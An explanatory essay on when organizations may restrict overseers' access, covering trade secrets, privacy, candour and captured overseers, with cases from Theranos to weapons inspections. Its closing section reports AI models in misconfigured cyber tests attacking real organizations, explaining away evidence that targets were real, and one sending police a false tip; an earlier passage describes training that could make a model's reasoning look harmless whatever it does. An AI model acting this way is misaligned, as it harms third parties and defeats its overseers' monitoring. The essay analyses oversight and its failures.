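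Prosecutors said Holmes also misled regulators in 2013 by leading them on a route through the premises that passed only other manufacturers' machines. If so, regulators saw the ordinary equipment while investors saw the Theranos device, and neither group saw enough to notice the contradiction. Theranos disputed related allegations. In a statement KQED published in 2016, the company said federal inspectors had made no finding on a claim that it had improperly hidden a laboratory.

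Employees were the first to report problems. Cheung and her colleague Tyler Shultz told management about failed quality checks in 2014, and the laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, resigned that November. John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal published his investigation in October 2015. By then the FDA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees blood-testing laboratories, had made unannounced visits. CMS said its visit was partly a response to a complaint. It found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, and in March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results its device had produced in the previous two years.

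The inspectors identified the Edison's failures without learning how to build the device, even though Theranos had stopped using it by July 2015, before they came. They found that the laboratory had kept reporting results after quality checks failed, and no rival could have copied the device from that finding. When an organization claims that information about a product is a trade secret, an overseer should therefore first ask for evidence of how well the product works.

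### When the secret is also the evidence

Evaluators sometimes need to know a trade secret because performance records are not enough. Suppose an AI developer finds that it can train models faster by rewarding them for a tidy chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Rivals would like to copy the method. But it might also teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do. Testing the finished model may not reveal this, because its reasoning would look harmless in the tests too. An evaluator therefore needs to know about the training method to judge how far to trust the reasoning.

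The overlap increases the evaluator's need to see the secret without making her more likely to leak it or making a leak more damaging, so it is a reason to let her see more. She can first ask whether any reward depended on the reasoning text, since the answer would reveal much less than the full method. If the answer is yes, she can read the relevant training code on the developer's premises. AI companies and their evaluators now negotiate terms like these.

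Publication is harder, because an evaluator can warn people not to rely on a model's reasoning without explaining how the developer trained it, but readers then have to trust her, and a rival may guess the method from the warning. The same problem arises under TSCA when a study finds that an unnamed chemical is dangerous. If the EPA approves a claim that a chemical's identity is confidential, it assigns the substance a code, so that people can connect documents about it without learning its name. The code helps researchers, but it doesn't tell a worker what she is breathing. The law therefore requires the agency to disclose confidential information when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

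### The incentive to invest

Companies also argue that they will spend less on research if overseers can see the results. Suppose a project costs *C* and the resulting secret is worth *V* if rivals never learn it. Without inspections, the company invests if *V* is greater than *C*. If inspections add a probability *q* that the secret leaks and loses all its value, the company invests only if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *C*. Inspections therefore deter projects whose secrets are worth between *C* and *C*/(1 − *q*).

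When a project costs $100 million and inspections carry a 2% risk of leaking its secret, they deter the company only if it expects the secret to be worth between $100 million and about $102 million. At a 20% risk, the upper limit rises to $125 million. Publication brings the risk close to 100% and could deter almost any project that depends on secrecy. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to publish trade secrets, but only a weak reason to withhold them from careful overseers.

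However, companies act on the leak risk they perceive, which may be higher than the real one. A start-up with a single valuable secret also cannot spread the risk as a large company can. The record under TSCA is somewhat reassuring. By 2005 the EPA had reviewed more than 32,000 new chemicals, which companies had submitted knowing that the agency would read their secrets. Nobody knows how many more they would have developed if they had not had to disclose them.

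In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets in pesticide data could be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. But a company that submitted data knowing the conditions for disclosure had no such claim when the government applied them. A legislature can therefore protect investment by setting the terms of access before companies spend their money.

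### Protection for whistleblowers

Overseers often learn where to look from employees, and a company can use trade-secret law to frighten those employees. Prosecutors said that Holmes tried to silence Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff with threats of lawsuits. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, enacted in May 2016, gives a person immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement, the employer cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee.

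The immunity has large gaps. It does not cover disclosing a trade secret to a journalist, or reporting a danger that breaks no law. It also would not protect an AI company's employee who disclosed a secret training method to a private evaluator, unless the evaluator was passing the report on to an official. The immunity does not expressly prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract either.

The EU directive goes further in some respects. It leaves intact any law that requires companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. It also requires courts to reject a company's claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, or who was exercising freedom of expression. These exceptions can cover a disclosure to the press, but an employee may not know whether a court will agree until after she has spoken. The difference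 would have mattered to the Theranos employees, because the American immunity, had it existed in 2015, would have protected a confidential complaint to CMS but not a conversation with Carreyrou.

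## Privacy and candour: information about people and from people

Hospitals and banks keep records on patients and customers who never agreed to let a regulator read about their illnesses or finances. An organization that withholds such records can argue that access would harm people who did nothing to bring about the inspection. Organizations also argue that staff who expect an overseer to read every remark and watch every attempt may stop speaking frankly or trying anything new.

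### Records about people who never agreed to inspection

Requiring overseers to keep what they learn confidential removes only part of the harm of letting them see private information, because a patient may be hurt simply by a stranger learning that she was treated for addiction. A trade secret, by contrast, does its owner no harm as long as the inspector doesn't reveal or use it.

On the other hand, regulators inspect hospitals largely to protect patients, and a patient with a dangerous surgeon is at greater risk if inspectors can't see the records than if they can. American health privacy law reflects this by letting hospitals give patient records to agencies that oversee health care, without asking each patient, when the law authorizes the inspection. The usual way to protect privacy is to limit what the overseer does with the records.

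A purpose limit means that an inspector may use patient records only for the inspection that justified access. Patients often fear later uses more than the first, for instance that a hygiene inspector will pass their addresses to the immigration police. This fear is more serious when a government demands a whole database. Minimization means taking no more information than the question requires. To check infection rates after surgery, an inspector needs the dates of operations and infections, but not the psychiatric notes in the same files. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes both principles.

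De-identification means removing names and other identifying details, usually by replacing them with a code. It works badly in small groups, because a description such as "58-year-old dentist" can be enough to identify someone in a village. For *The Transparency Paradox*, a study of a Chinese phone factory, Bernstein (2012) had to remove details that identified workers before sharing results with anyone, including the company board member who had arranged his access. Only he and three student researchers could see identifiable data. He judged that anonymity was practical only because the site had 65,000 employees.

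As with security, a monitor can ask who already reads the records. A bank that lets a marketing agency search its customers' accounts has little basis for refusing a regulator who offers stricter terms.

### Checking a lender without names

Suppose a bank's written rule is to approve a loan for anyone whose debt payments take up no more than 35% of their income and who has missed no payment in two years. A regulator suspects that the bank favours one district over another, so she asks for one row of data per application, with a code instead of the applicant's name.

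| Code | District | Debt payments as share of income | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | North | 31% | 0 | Approved |
| 0562 | South | 30% | 0 | Refused |
| 0733 | North | 38% | 0 | Approved |
| 0891 | South | 41% | 1 | Refused |

Applicant 0562 met the rule but did not get a loan, and applicant 0733 got a loan without meeting it. The regulator can ask the bank to explain these two decisions and needs to open only two files instead of thousands.

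She can also look for a pattern. Suppose 200 applicants from each district met the rule, and the bank approved 190 (95%) from North and 150 (75%) from South. If the bank treated the districts alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the bank may have considered something the table leaves out, such as job security, but the bank now has to say what it was.

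The bank prepares the table, so it could drop unfavourable rows or alter figures. The regulator should pick some codes at random, compare those rows with the original files at the bank, and check that the number of rows matches the number of applications in the bank's log. The list that links codes to names can stay at the bank.

Some questions do require names. To find out whether the bank lends to its directors' relatives, or to people who don't exist, she has to know who the borrowers are. Even then she can compare the lists on the premises and take away only the matches.

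### The curtain in the phone factory

The argument about staff has unusually good evidence, because Bernstein tested it in an experiment. The experiment took place in what was then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world, which belonged to a company he calls Precision. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, and coloured hats showed everyone's job.

Bernstein first placed three students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Their new colleagues taught them faster ways to do the job, then taught them to switch to the official method whenever a manager or customer came into view. One student estimated that the workers' way of applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official one. Output fell when managers watched. The open floor made hiding easier because workers could see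 managers coming. On one line, the whiteboard showed an output of exactly 240 units every hour, whatever the line had produced.

The workers had little financial reason to work faster, because the factory paid them a flat rate per shift. They told the students that explaining an improvement to management took more effort than hiding it. One veteran said that managers wanted data that workers did not have.

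Bernstein returned to run the experiment on lines that made data cards for computers. He had planned to increase visibility, but a worker remarked that her line would be much more productive behind a curtain, and he adopted her idea. He chose two of the 16 lines at random and had curtains put around them for five months. Each line had two shifts, so the curtains covered four of the 32 line-shifts.

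Average output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other 28 line-shifts fell from 219 to 218. Bernstein reports gains of as much as 10–15%. In his statistical models, the average effect is between about 15 and 25 units an hour, or roughly 7% to 12%. The group that started on nights improved about as much as the group that started on days, even though workers on the night shift believed that the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. This suggests that workers didn't speed up just because they felt chosen for a study.

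Behind the curtain, workers swapped stations to clear bottlenecks and learned one another's jobs. One supervisor had the workers on his line copy English error messages that nobody could read, got an engineer to translate them, and posted the translations beside the computers. Workers also tried out ideas before having to defend them, and fewer people came over to chat.

Overseers could still check the work behind the curtain. The factory's computer system went on recording every unit and its quality, analysts noticed the improvement within about a month, and managers could walk in. The workers moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept writing smooth, false figures on it. An overseer could therefore have learned the true figures from the automatic record, but not from the whiteboard, which was meant for visitors.

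The experiment covered only two lines in one factory, and the product cycle ended before Bernstein could remove the curtains to see whether output fell again. He also measured output per line instead of per worker. In the first study, lines had hidden extra workers from visitors, so some of the gain may have come from extra workers. Workers also hid some habits that a safety inspector should see. They cut the fingertips off their protective gloves and put on whole pairs when a customer came. They said that many tasks did not need gloves, which may be true, but an inspector should check that.

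### Watching actions and watching results

Bernstein's workers kept using their own methods when nobody was looking, but experts who advise or decide may give up their own judgement when they are watched. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) explains mathematically how this happens.

His model has an expert who wants to look able and a principal who wants good decisions. For example, the expert could be a fund manager choosing between two investments, A and B, which are equally likely to be the one that does well. Half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which, including the managers. An able manager always recognizes a year when A will do well but has to guess in a year when B will. The other managers always guess.

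If every manager follows his own judgement, an investor who sees both the choice and the winner will update her opinion as follows.

| Choice | Winner | Chance that the manager is able |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2/3 |
| A | B | 1/2 |
| B | A | 0 |
| B | B | 1/2 |

Whichever investment does better, the manager looks at least as good for having chosen A, so even a manager whose own analysis points to B will choose A. Once all managers do this, they are right half the time and the investor learns nothing about which managers are able.

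Now suppose the investor sees only whether the fund did well. The chance that the manager is able is 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure, so he does best by following his own analysis, which gives him the best chance of success. Able managers are then right three-quarters of the time and the others half the time, for an average of 5/8. The investor gets better decisions and also learns something about how able her manager is.

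The result depends on one choice being much better evidence of ability than the other. If able managers could also recognize at least three-quarters of the years in which B wins, they would follow their judgement even under observation, and the investor would gain by watching. Prat also finds that the more reliably a principal sees results, the more of the expert's actions she can watch without making the expert conform. He infers that a decision should stay secret until people can see its consequences. He notes that Sweden releases the working papers behind a public decision only after officials have carried it out.

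Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that watching results can also leave the principal worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be seen to be right will choose whatever is most likely to be correct. But if missing a bridge defect would do a thousand times as much harm as a needless repair, the engineer should order the repair even when the bridge is probably sound.

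Field evidence for Prat's mechanism is thin. He cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose clients mostly look at returns. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

A promise not to look is also hard to trust, because once the expert has acted, the principal always gains by looking at what he did. In Prat's model, she gains most in the cases where the expectation that she will look does the most damage. An overseer who promises not to read drafts therefore needs a rule that holds her to it.

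### Overruling and initiative

An overseer's power to intervene can also discourage people from finding things out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board may have the right to reject any project, but if only the manager understands the projects, the board will usually approve what he proposes.

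In their model, the board learns enough to choose for itself with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. An informed board picks its own favourite project. Otherwise it accepts the manager's proposal, if he has one. The manager's research therefore benefits him only when the board is uninformed. If his favourite project is worth *b* to him, he works until the marginal disutility of effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*, so he puts in less effort as *E* rises.

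Suppose, for example, that the manager's costs are such that *e* = 1 − *E*, and that his favourite project gives the board 80% of the value of its own favourite. The board's expected benefit, as a share of the maximum, is then *E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)². A board that never informs itself gets 80%. A board that is informed 40% of the time gets about 69%, because it has discouraged the manager without replacing his work. A board that is informed 90% of the time gets about 91%. These figures leave out the cost of the board's own research, which would make close supervision less worthwhile.

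Aghion and Tirole also consider when a manager will share what he knows. If the final decision is his, a better-informed board can only help him, so he has reason to share it. If the board can overrule him and wants very different things, he does better to withhold it. An overseer who only checks results and doesn't choose projects should discourage initiative much less than a board that intervenes.

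They note an exception: more checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. A research director can reasonably ask a board not to second-guess every experiment, but he can't use the same argument to stop auditors from checking his expenses.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has gone furthest in giving up punishment to get information. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no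 system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it also fined pilots and suspended their licences. It recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association). The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the reporting system, which opened in April 1976.

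Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and deletes its own record of the name. It adds selected reports to a public database without identifying details, and destroys the originals.

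Someone who breaks a rule and reports it can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the reporter in violation in the previous five years. She must also have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known of it. This waiver of penalties does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a lack of competence.

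NASA keeps names hidden, but it alerts whoever can fix a hazard that a report describes, such as a confusing taxiway or a faulty navigation aid. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots might misread. The FAA joins a monthly call about the alerts, and between 2014 and 2023 it asked NASA for more searches of the database than any other organization did.

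The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts.

These numbers make it likely that the FAA learns more this way than it would by asking for names. They don't prove it, because nobody ran a comparable system without confidentiality. Some people surely file mainly for the protection. Since reporting is voluntary, the counts also can't be used to estimate how common a hazard is. Once NASA has destroyed the originals, nobody can check whether an analyst missed something.

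### The deliberative process privilege

Governments make a similar argument for keeping their internal advice secret. In 1974, after President Nixon refused to hand over tapes of his conversations during the Watergate affair, the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It ordered him to surrender the tapes anyway, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial.

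The deliberative process privilege applies the candour argument to ordinary government agencies. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may withhold a document that it wrote as part of the debate before a decision, such as a draft or a recommendation. The privilege generally doesn't cover facts that the agency can separate from the advice, or reasoning that it has adopted as its own. Since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee harm from releasing a document in order to withhold it, and it can't use the privilege for documents 25 or more years old.

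Critics say that agencies use the privilege to hide bad decisions, and some call the exemption the "withhold it because you want to" rule. A 2021 Supreme Court case shows what worries them. Staff at two federal wildlife agencies had drafted opinions that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water would endanger protected species, but the agencies never issued them. After the Environmental Protection Agency changed the rule, the wildlife agencies issued a final opinion that the revised rule would not endanger those species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts, and the Court held that the agencies could withhold them.

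The agencies had a reasonable argument, because their staff had been commenting on a proposal that later changed. But outsiders could not use the drafts to judge whether the changes had dealt with the danger. The evidence for the candour argument is also weaker than courts often assume. In 1974 the Supreme Court relied on "human experience" rather than any measurement, and an official who expects readers may write more carefully as well as less frankly. Prat's model supports secrecy while a decision is pending, but gives much less support to keeping drafts secret for 25 years, long after most results are known.

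An inspector general who reads a draft in confidence doesn't expose its author to press coverage. But if she can affect the author's career, he may still be guarded in what he writes, so her power over him matters as well as her discretion.

### Outcomes, and the person under inspection

Privacy and candour can justify withholding a patient's name or an adviser's first draft, but they don't justify a hospital hiding how many patients died, or a ministry hiding what it decided and what followed. A German court drew this line when it protected the Federal Security Council's discussions of arms exports but required the government to disclose the sales themselves. Sometimes an outcome identifies a person, as when a hospital has only one heart surgeon. The overseer should still get the surgeon's results, but the hospital can ask the overseer not to publish them in a form that names the surgeon.

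Privacy and candour are weaker grounds for restriction when the person they protect is the one under inspection. A nurse who reports a medication error needs protection from her superiors. If the chief executive may have ignored her report, his messages about it are not part of his private life. Similarly, American courts often refuse the deliberative process privilege when there is reason to think the documents would reveal government misconduct. The candour argument also depends on people having careers and reputations to lose, so it may not apply when AI agents do the work.

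An organization that withholds information often says it is protecting someone else's privacy or candour. A minister who overrode her engineers may say she is withholding their memos so that they will keep writing frankly. An overseer can ask the engineers whether they want the memos withheld, provided the conversation is private and the minister doesn't learn how each of them answered.

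## Overseers who are captured, compromised or incompetent

An organization that cites security, trade secrets or privacy usually accepts that the overseer may inspect it, and argues about the terms. It can also object to the overseer itself, saying that the regulator works for a competitor, that a foreign intelligence service reads the inspectors' reports, or that the inspectors will break something. These complaints are harder to judge than any claim about the information. If one is true, a confidentiality agreement may be useless, because it relies on the overseer to keep its word or follow instructions. But an organization can also use a false complaint as an excuse to refuse every request from the people best placed to correct it.

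### Capture

A captured overseer serves the interests of a party other than the one it should serve. The American economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule takes $1 from each of ten million customers and gives the money to ten firms. Each firm gains $1 million and will pay lobbyists to keep the rule, but a customer who loses $1 has little reason to fight it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

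He also studied American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad between them. A second station on its route doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, so the rule makes sense mainly as protection for railroads. A Texas haulier who complained that his regulator served the railroads could have cited the rule itself as good evidence.

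*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models how capture works. A legislature relies on an agency to tell it whether a company's costs are low. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are, which it can hide but cannot forge. If the agency hides the proof, the legislature has to allow for high costs and the company keeps the difference, so the company will pay the agency to hide it.

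Suppose the difference is $20 million, and favours such as future jobs cost the company $1.25 for every $1 they are worth to the officials. The company can then offer favours worth up to $16 million. To keep the officials honest, the legislature must either reward them by at least that much for reporting what they find or reduce the difference. Laffont and Tirole show that the legislature will reduce it somewhat by giving companies weaker incentives to cut costs. They also find that an interest group has more power over an agency when the group gains from keeping the legislature ignorant.

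In this model the company and the captured agency both profit, so the company has no reason to keep the agency out. An organization that refuses access because of capture is therefore claiming that someone else has captured the overseer, as the railroads had in Texas. Capture by the inspected organization is at least as dangerous, but outsiders will have to raise it. An organization that never complains about its overseer may have captured it.

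Evaluators of AI models could face this pressure. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that assesses AI developers, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. But AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company could withdraw these after a harsh report, so METR has something to lose, but that isn't evidence that it has softened a finding. KSL also reports that METR publicly criticized a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic for understating how much the company's work had sped up, which a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done.

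### Compromise and incompetence

An overseer is compromised when an outside party can use the overseer's access or read what the overseer learns, for instance through a planted agent or a hacked network. The overseer's leaders may be honest and unaware of it. An incompetent overseer lacks the skill or care to inspect without doing damage, or to understand what it finds.

| Defect | Evidence that would show it | What the organization can reasonably ask for |
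|---|---|---|
| Capture | Decisions that make sense only as favours to one party; payments, job offers | A different overseer |
| Compromise | Leaked material traced to the overseer; unexplained devices, accounts or data transfers | Control over equipment and copies until the overseer closes the leak |
| Incompetence | A record of errors; missing training or safeguards | Training, supervision and a short delay |

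A monitor can sometimes tell capture from incompetence by checking which side the errors favour. Suppose reviewers agree that a railroad regulator decided 20 cases wrongly. If the errors came from carelessness and were equally likely to help either side, the chance that at least 16 would favour the railroads is about 0.6%. Such a result suggests a cause other than carelessness, although that cause could be honest prejudice rather than a favour to the railroads.

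Incompetence is probably the easiest of the three to show, and it justifies the least restriction. All inspectorates make mistakes, as do the organizations they inspect, so incompetence is a good reason to restrict access only if the inspectors are clearly worse at handling the material than the people who already handle it.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up an inspectorate, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq did. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it most of its inspectors and to supply aerial photographs and other intelligence. Iraqi officials complained for years that the American inspectors were spies, and in late 1997 Iraq expelled them.

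In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on the Iraqi government. In March, Barton Gellman of the Post reported that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that served UNSCOM's remote cameras. They had used it to listen to the Iraqi military for nearly three years, without telling UNSCOM.

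UNSCOM had also intercepted Iraqi communications itself, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq moved hidden material. The units that moved it also guarded the president, Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that helped inspectors find documents could also help an air force locate him. In December 1998, within a day of the inspectors' departure, American and British aircraft bombed sites that belonged to some of those units. American officials said that their intelligence services had been helping the inspectors, which was true of some of the work. But the hidden equipment served a different purpose, and on that point Iraq's complaint had substance.

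Iraq was also deceiving the inspectors. In 1991 it declared only some of its chemical weapons and denied having had any biological ones. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, without keeping proper records. It did not admit until July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. It revealed much more that August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. From then on, Iraqi officials could not prove their claim that no weapons remained, and the inspectors had good reason to suspect another lie.

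The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their main stated reason was that Iraq still had such weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the later stage of the American search for them, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there was no credible sign it had made more. His team found a small number of old chemical munitions but no militarily significant stocks. Iraq's ability to build a nuclear weapon had declined steadily since 1991.

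Duelfer concluded that Saddam mainly wanted to end the UN's economic sanctions, and meant to rebuild his weapons programmes afterwards. He also concluded that Saddam wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s, to keep believing that Iraq might have such weapons. The evidence for these motives is weaker than the evidence about stockpiles. It came largely from interrogations of Saddam and his aides, and Duelfer found no written plan for reviving the programmes. Duelfer had also been UNSCOM's deputy head, so he was reviewing a dispute he had taken part in. But his main finding went against his own government's case for the war, which makes it easier to believe.

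The spying gave Iraq a good reason to demand different inspectors and UN control of all their equipment. The UN largely met the first demand in December 1999, when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than their home governments. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for nearly three years. It had other grievances, especially the sanctions, but it could no longer justify keeping inspectors out by objecting to UNSCOM's staff.

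The spying also gave Iraq no reason to destroy weapons in secret. If it had destroyed them in front of witnesses, even from a neutral country, it could have shown that they were gone. Its deception misled foreign governments and, according to Duelfer, some of Saddam's own generals, who learned only shortly before the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons. The war and its aftermath killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The deception was only one cause of the war. American intelligence agencies also made serious errors, and UNMOVIC, which had returned to Iraq in November 2002, was finding no stockpiles and had asked for more time.

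### DOGE and the Social Security records

In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut waste, and ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. At the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, a DOGE team asked for databases that held people's Social Security numbers, earnings, bank details and medical information. The agency's acting head, Michelle King, left in February after a dispute over access, according to press reports. Her successor gave the team access. Two trade unions and an association of retirees then sued.

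The government argued that the team was looking for fraud and out-of-date records, such as those of dead people listed as alive. Its members worked for the agency, and federal privacy law allows an agency's employees to see records they need for their duties. The unions replied that the team had never shown why it needed identifiable records on nearly everyone in the country, and that some members had started work before completing the usual training and background checks.

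Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, agreed with the unions. In March she temporarily blocked the team's access, calling its search a "fishing expedition", and in April she issued a longer-lasting order. Under that order, the team could see anonymized data once its members had completed their training and checks. To see identifiable records, a member had to explain in writing why anonymized ones were not enough. An appeals court left the order in place by nine votes to six. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended it while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. The majority gave almost no reasons and did not finally decide whether the access was lawful.

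In August 2025 the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without independent security controls. The agency answered that the data was secure and that it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department told Hollander that some of the agency's earlier statements to her had been wrong. Team members had shared data with one another through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved for this, and the agency could not establish what they had shared or whether it was still there. One member had emailed people outside the agency a locked file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Another had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. The agency had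 not seen evidence that the group received any data.

So the objection to this overseer was stronger than the courts knew when they ruled. The unapproved server suggests incompetence and created a risk of compromise, and the agreement with the political group would support a claim of capture. Neither proves that the team misused the records on a large scale or that its search for fraud was a pretext. The team used the server and sent the file before Hollander's first order, so her conditions would have had to be in place from the day the team arrived to prevent either.

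King left, the unions went to court, and Borges filed a formal complaint. The Supreme Court's order shows that such methods can fail, at least for a time. But the people who distrusted DOGE did not delete the databases or feed its team false figures. The records survived, and the agency could later use them to correct what it had told the judge.

### The misconfigured AI tests of 2026

To test whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack, evaluators give it a fictional target on a closed network. They usually switch off some of its safeguards first, to see what it can do without them. If the network isn't really closed, the model can attack real organizations with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

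Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this had happened to three organizations. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, had built the evaluations. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's real data. Anthropic had started its search only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations to warn them, and neither had noticed anything.

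Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

Irregular accepted part of the blame in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company wrote that it had unintentionally left internet access on and had given a fictional target the same name as a real website, a match its usual background check had missed. It argued that the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run.

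An overseer that reads only a sample can easily miss such rare events. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organization. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. She would have had to read about 15,000 to have a 50% chance. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

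The two companies' accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traced the issue to one evaluation scenario and saw nothing particularly notable in how any specific model had behaved. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In July it also described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. On 9 September Anthropic revised that view and reported a fourth incident, from January, also in an evaluation by the same partner. It concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. When its researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

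On this evidence, Irregular was at fault for opening the path to the internet and for choosing the name. Anthropic seems at least as much at fault. It trained the models, told them something false about their surroundings without checking it, set no limits on where they could look for the target, and failed for months to notice what its own transcripts contained. But most of the evidence comes from the two companies, and each has a reputation to protect. Anthropic has signed an agreement that lets METR investigate for at least eight weeks and question its employees. The agreement proved useful before METR reported anything, because Anthropic, while assembling material for METR, found transcripts of the fourth incident that its own earlier search had missed.

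Irregular works for the developers and has no power to correct them, so it is an overseer only in a loose sense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is closer to a real overseer, and it had a similar failure. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in July, AI agents had acted against real people and organizations without permission. AISI had deliberately left the internet on to make the test realistic. It admitted that it had judged this risk acceptable for older models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement. Some of its prompts were also faulty, leaving the agents with no apparent solution inside the exercise, and nobody had built live monitoring for the test. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of its first security alert, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

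In response to its own incidents, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, including those run by outside testers. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external ones. In return for access to unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, it asked evaluators to commit to keeping the test network off the internet by default, checking this before every evaluation, telling the model what is out of bounds, and watching it in real time. When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to see whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

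This restriction was reasonable. It concerned a specific danger that evaluators had already shown they could not contain, it lasted less than six weeks, and the conditions for ending it addressed the errors that had caused it. Anthropic also applied the practices to itself, as it needed to, because outsiders were not the only weak point. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* later described less serious lapses in evaluations that the company had run without a partner. In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July, and Anthropic did not discover it until late September.

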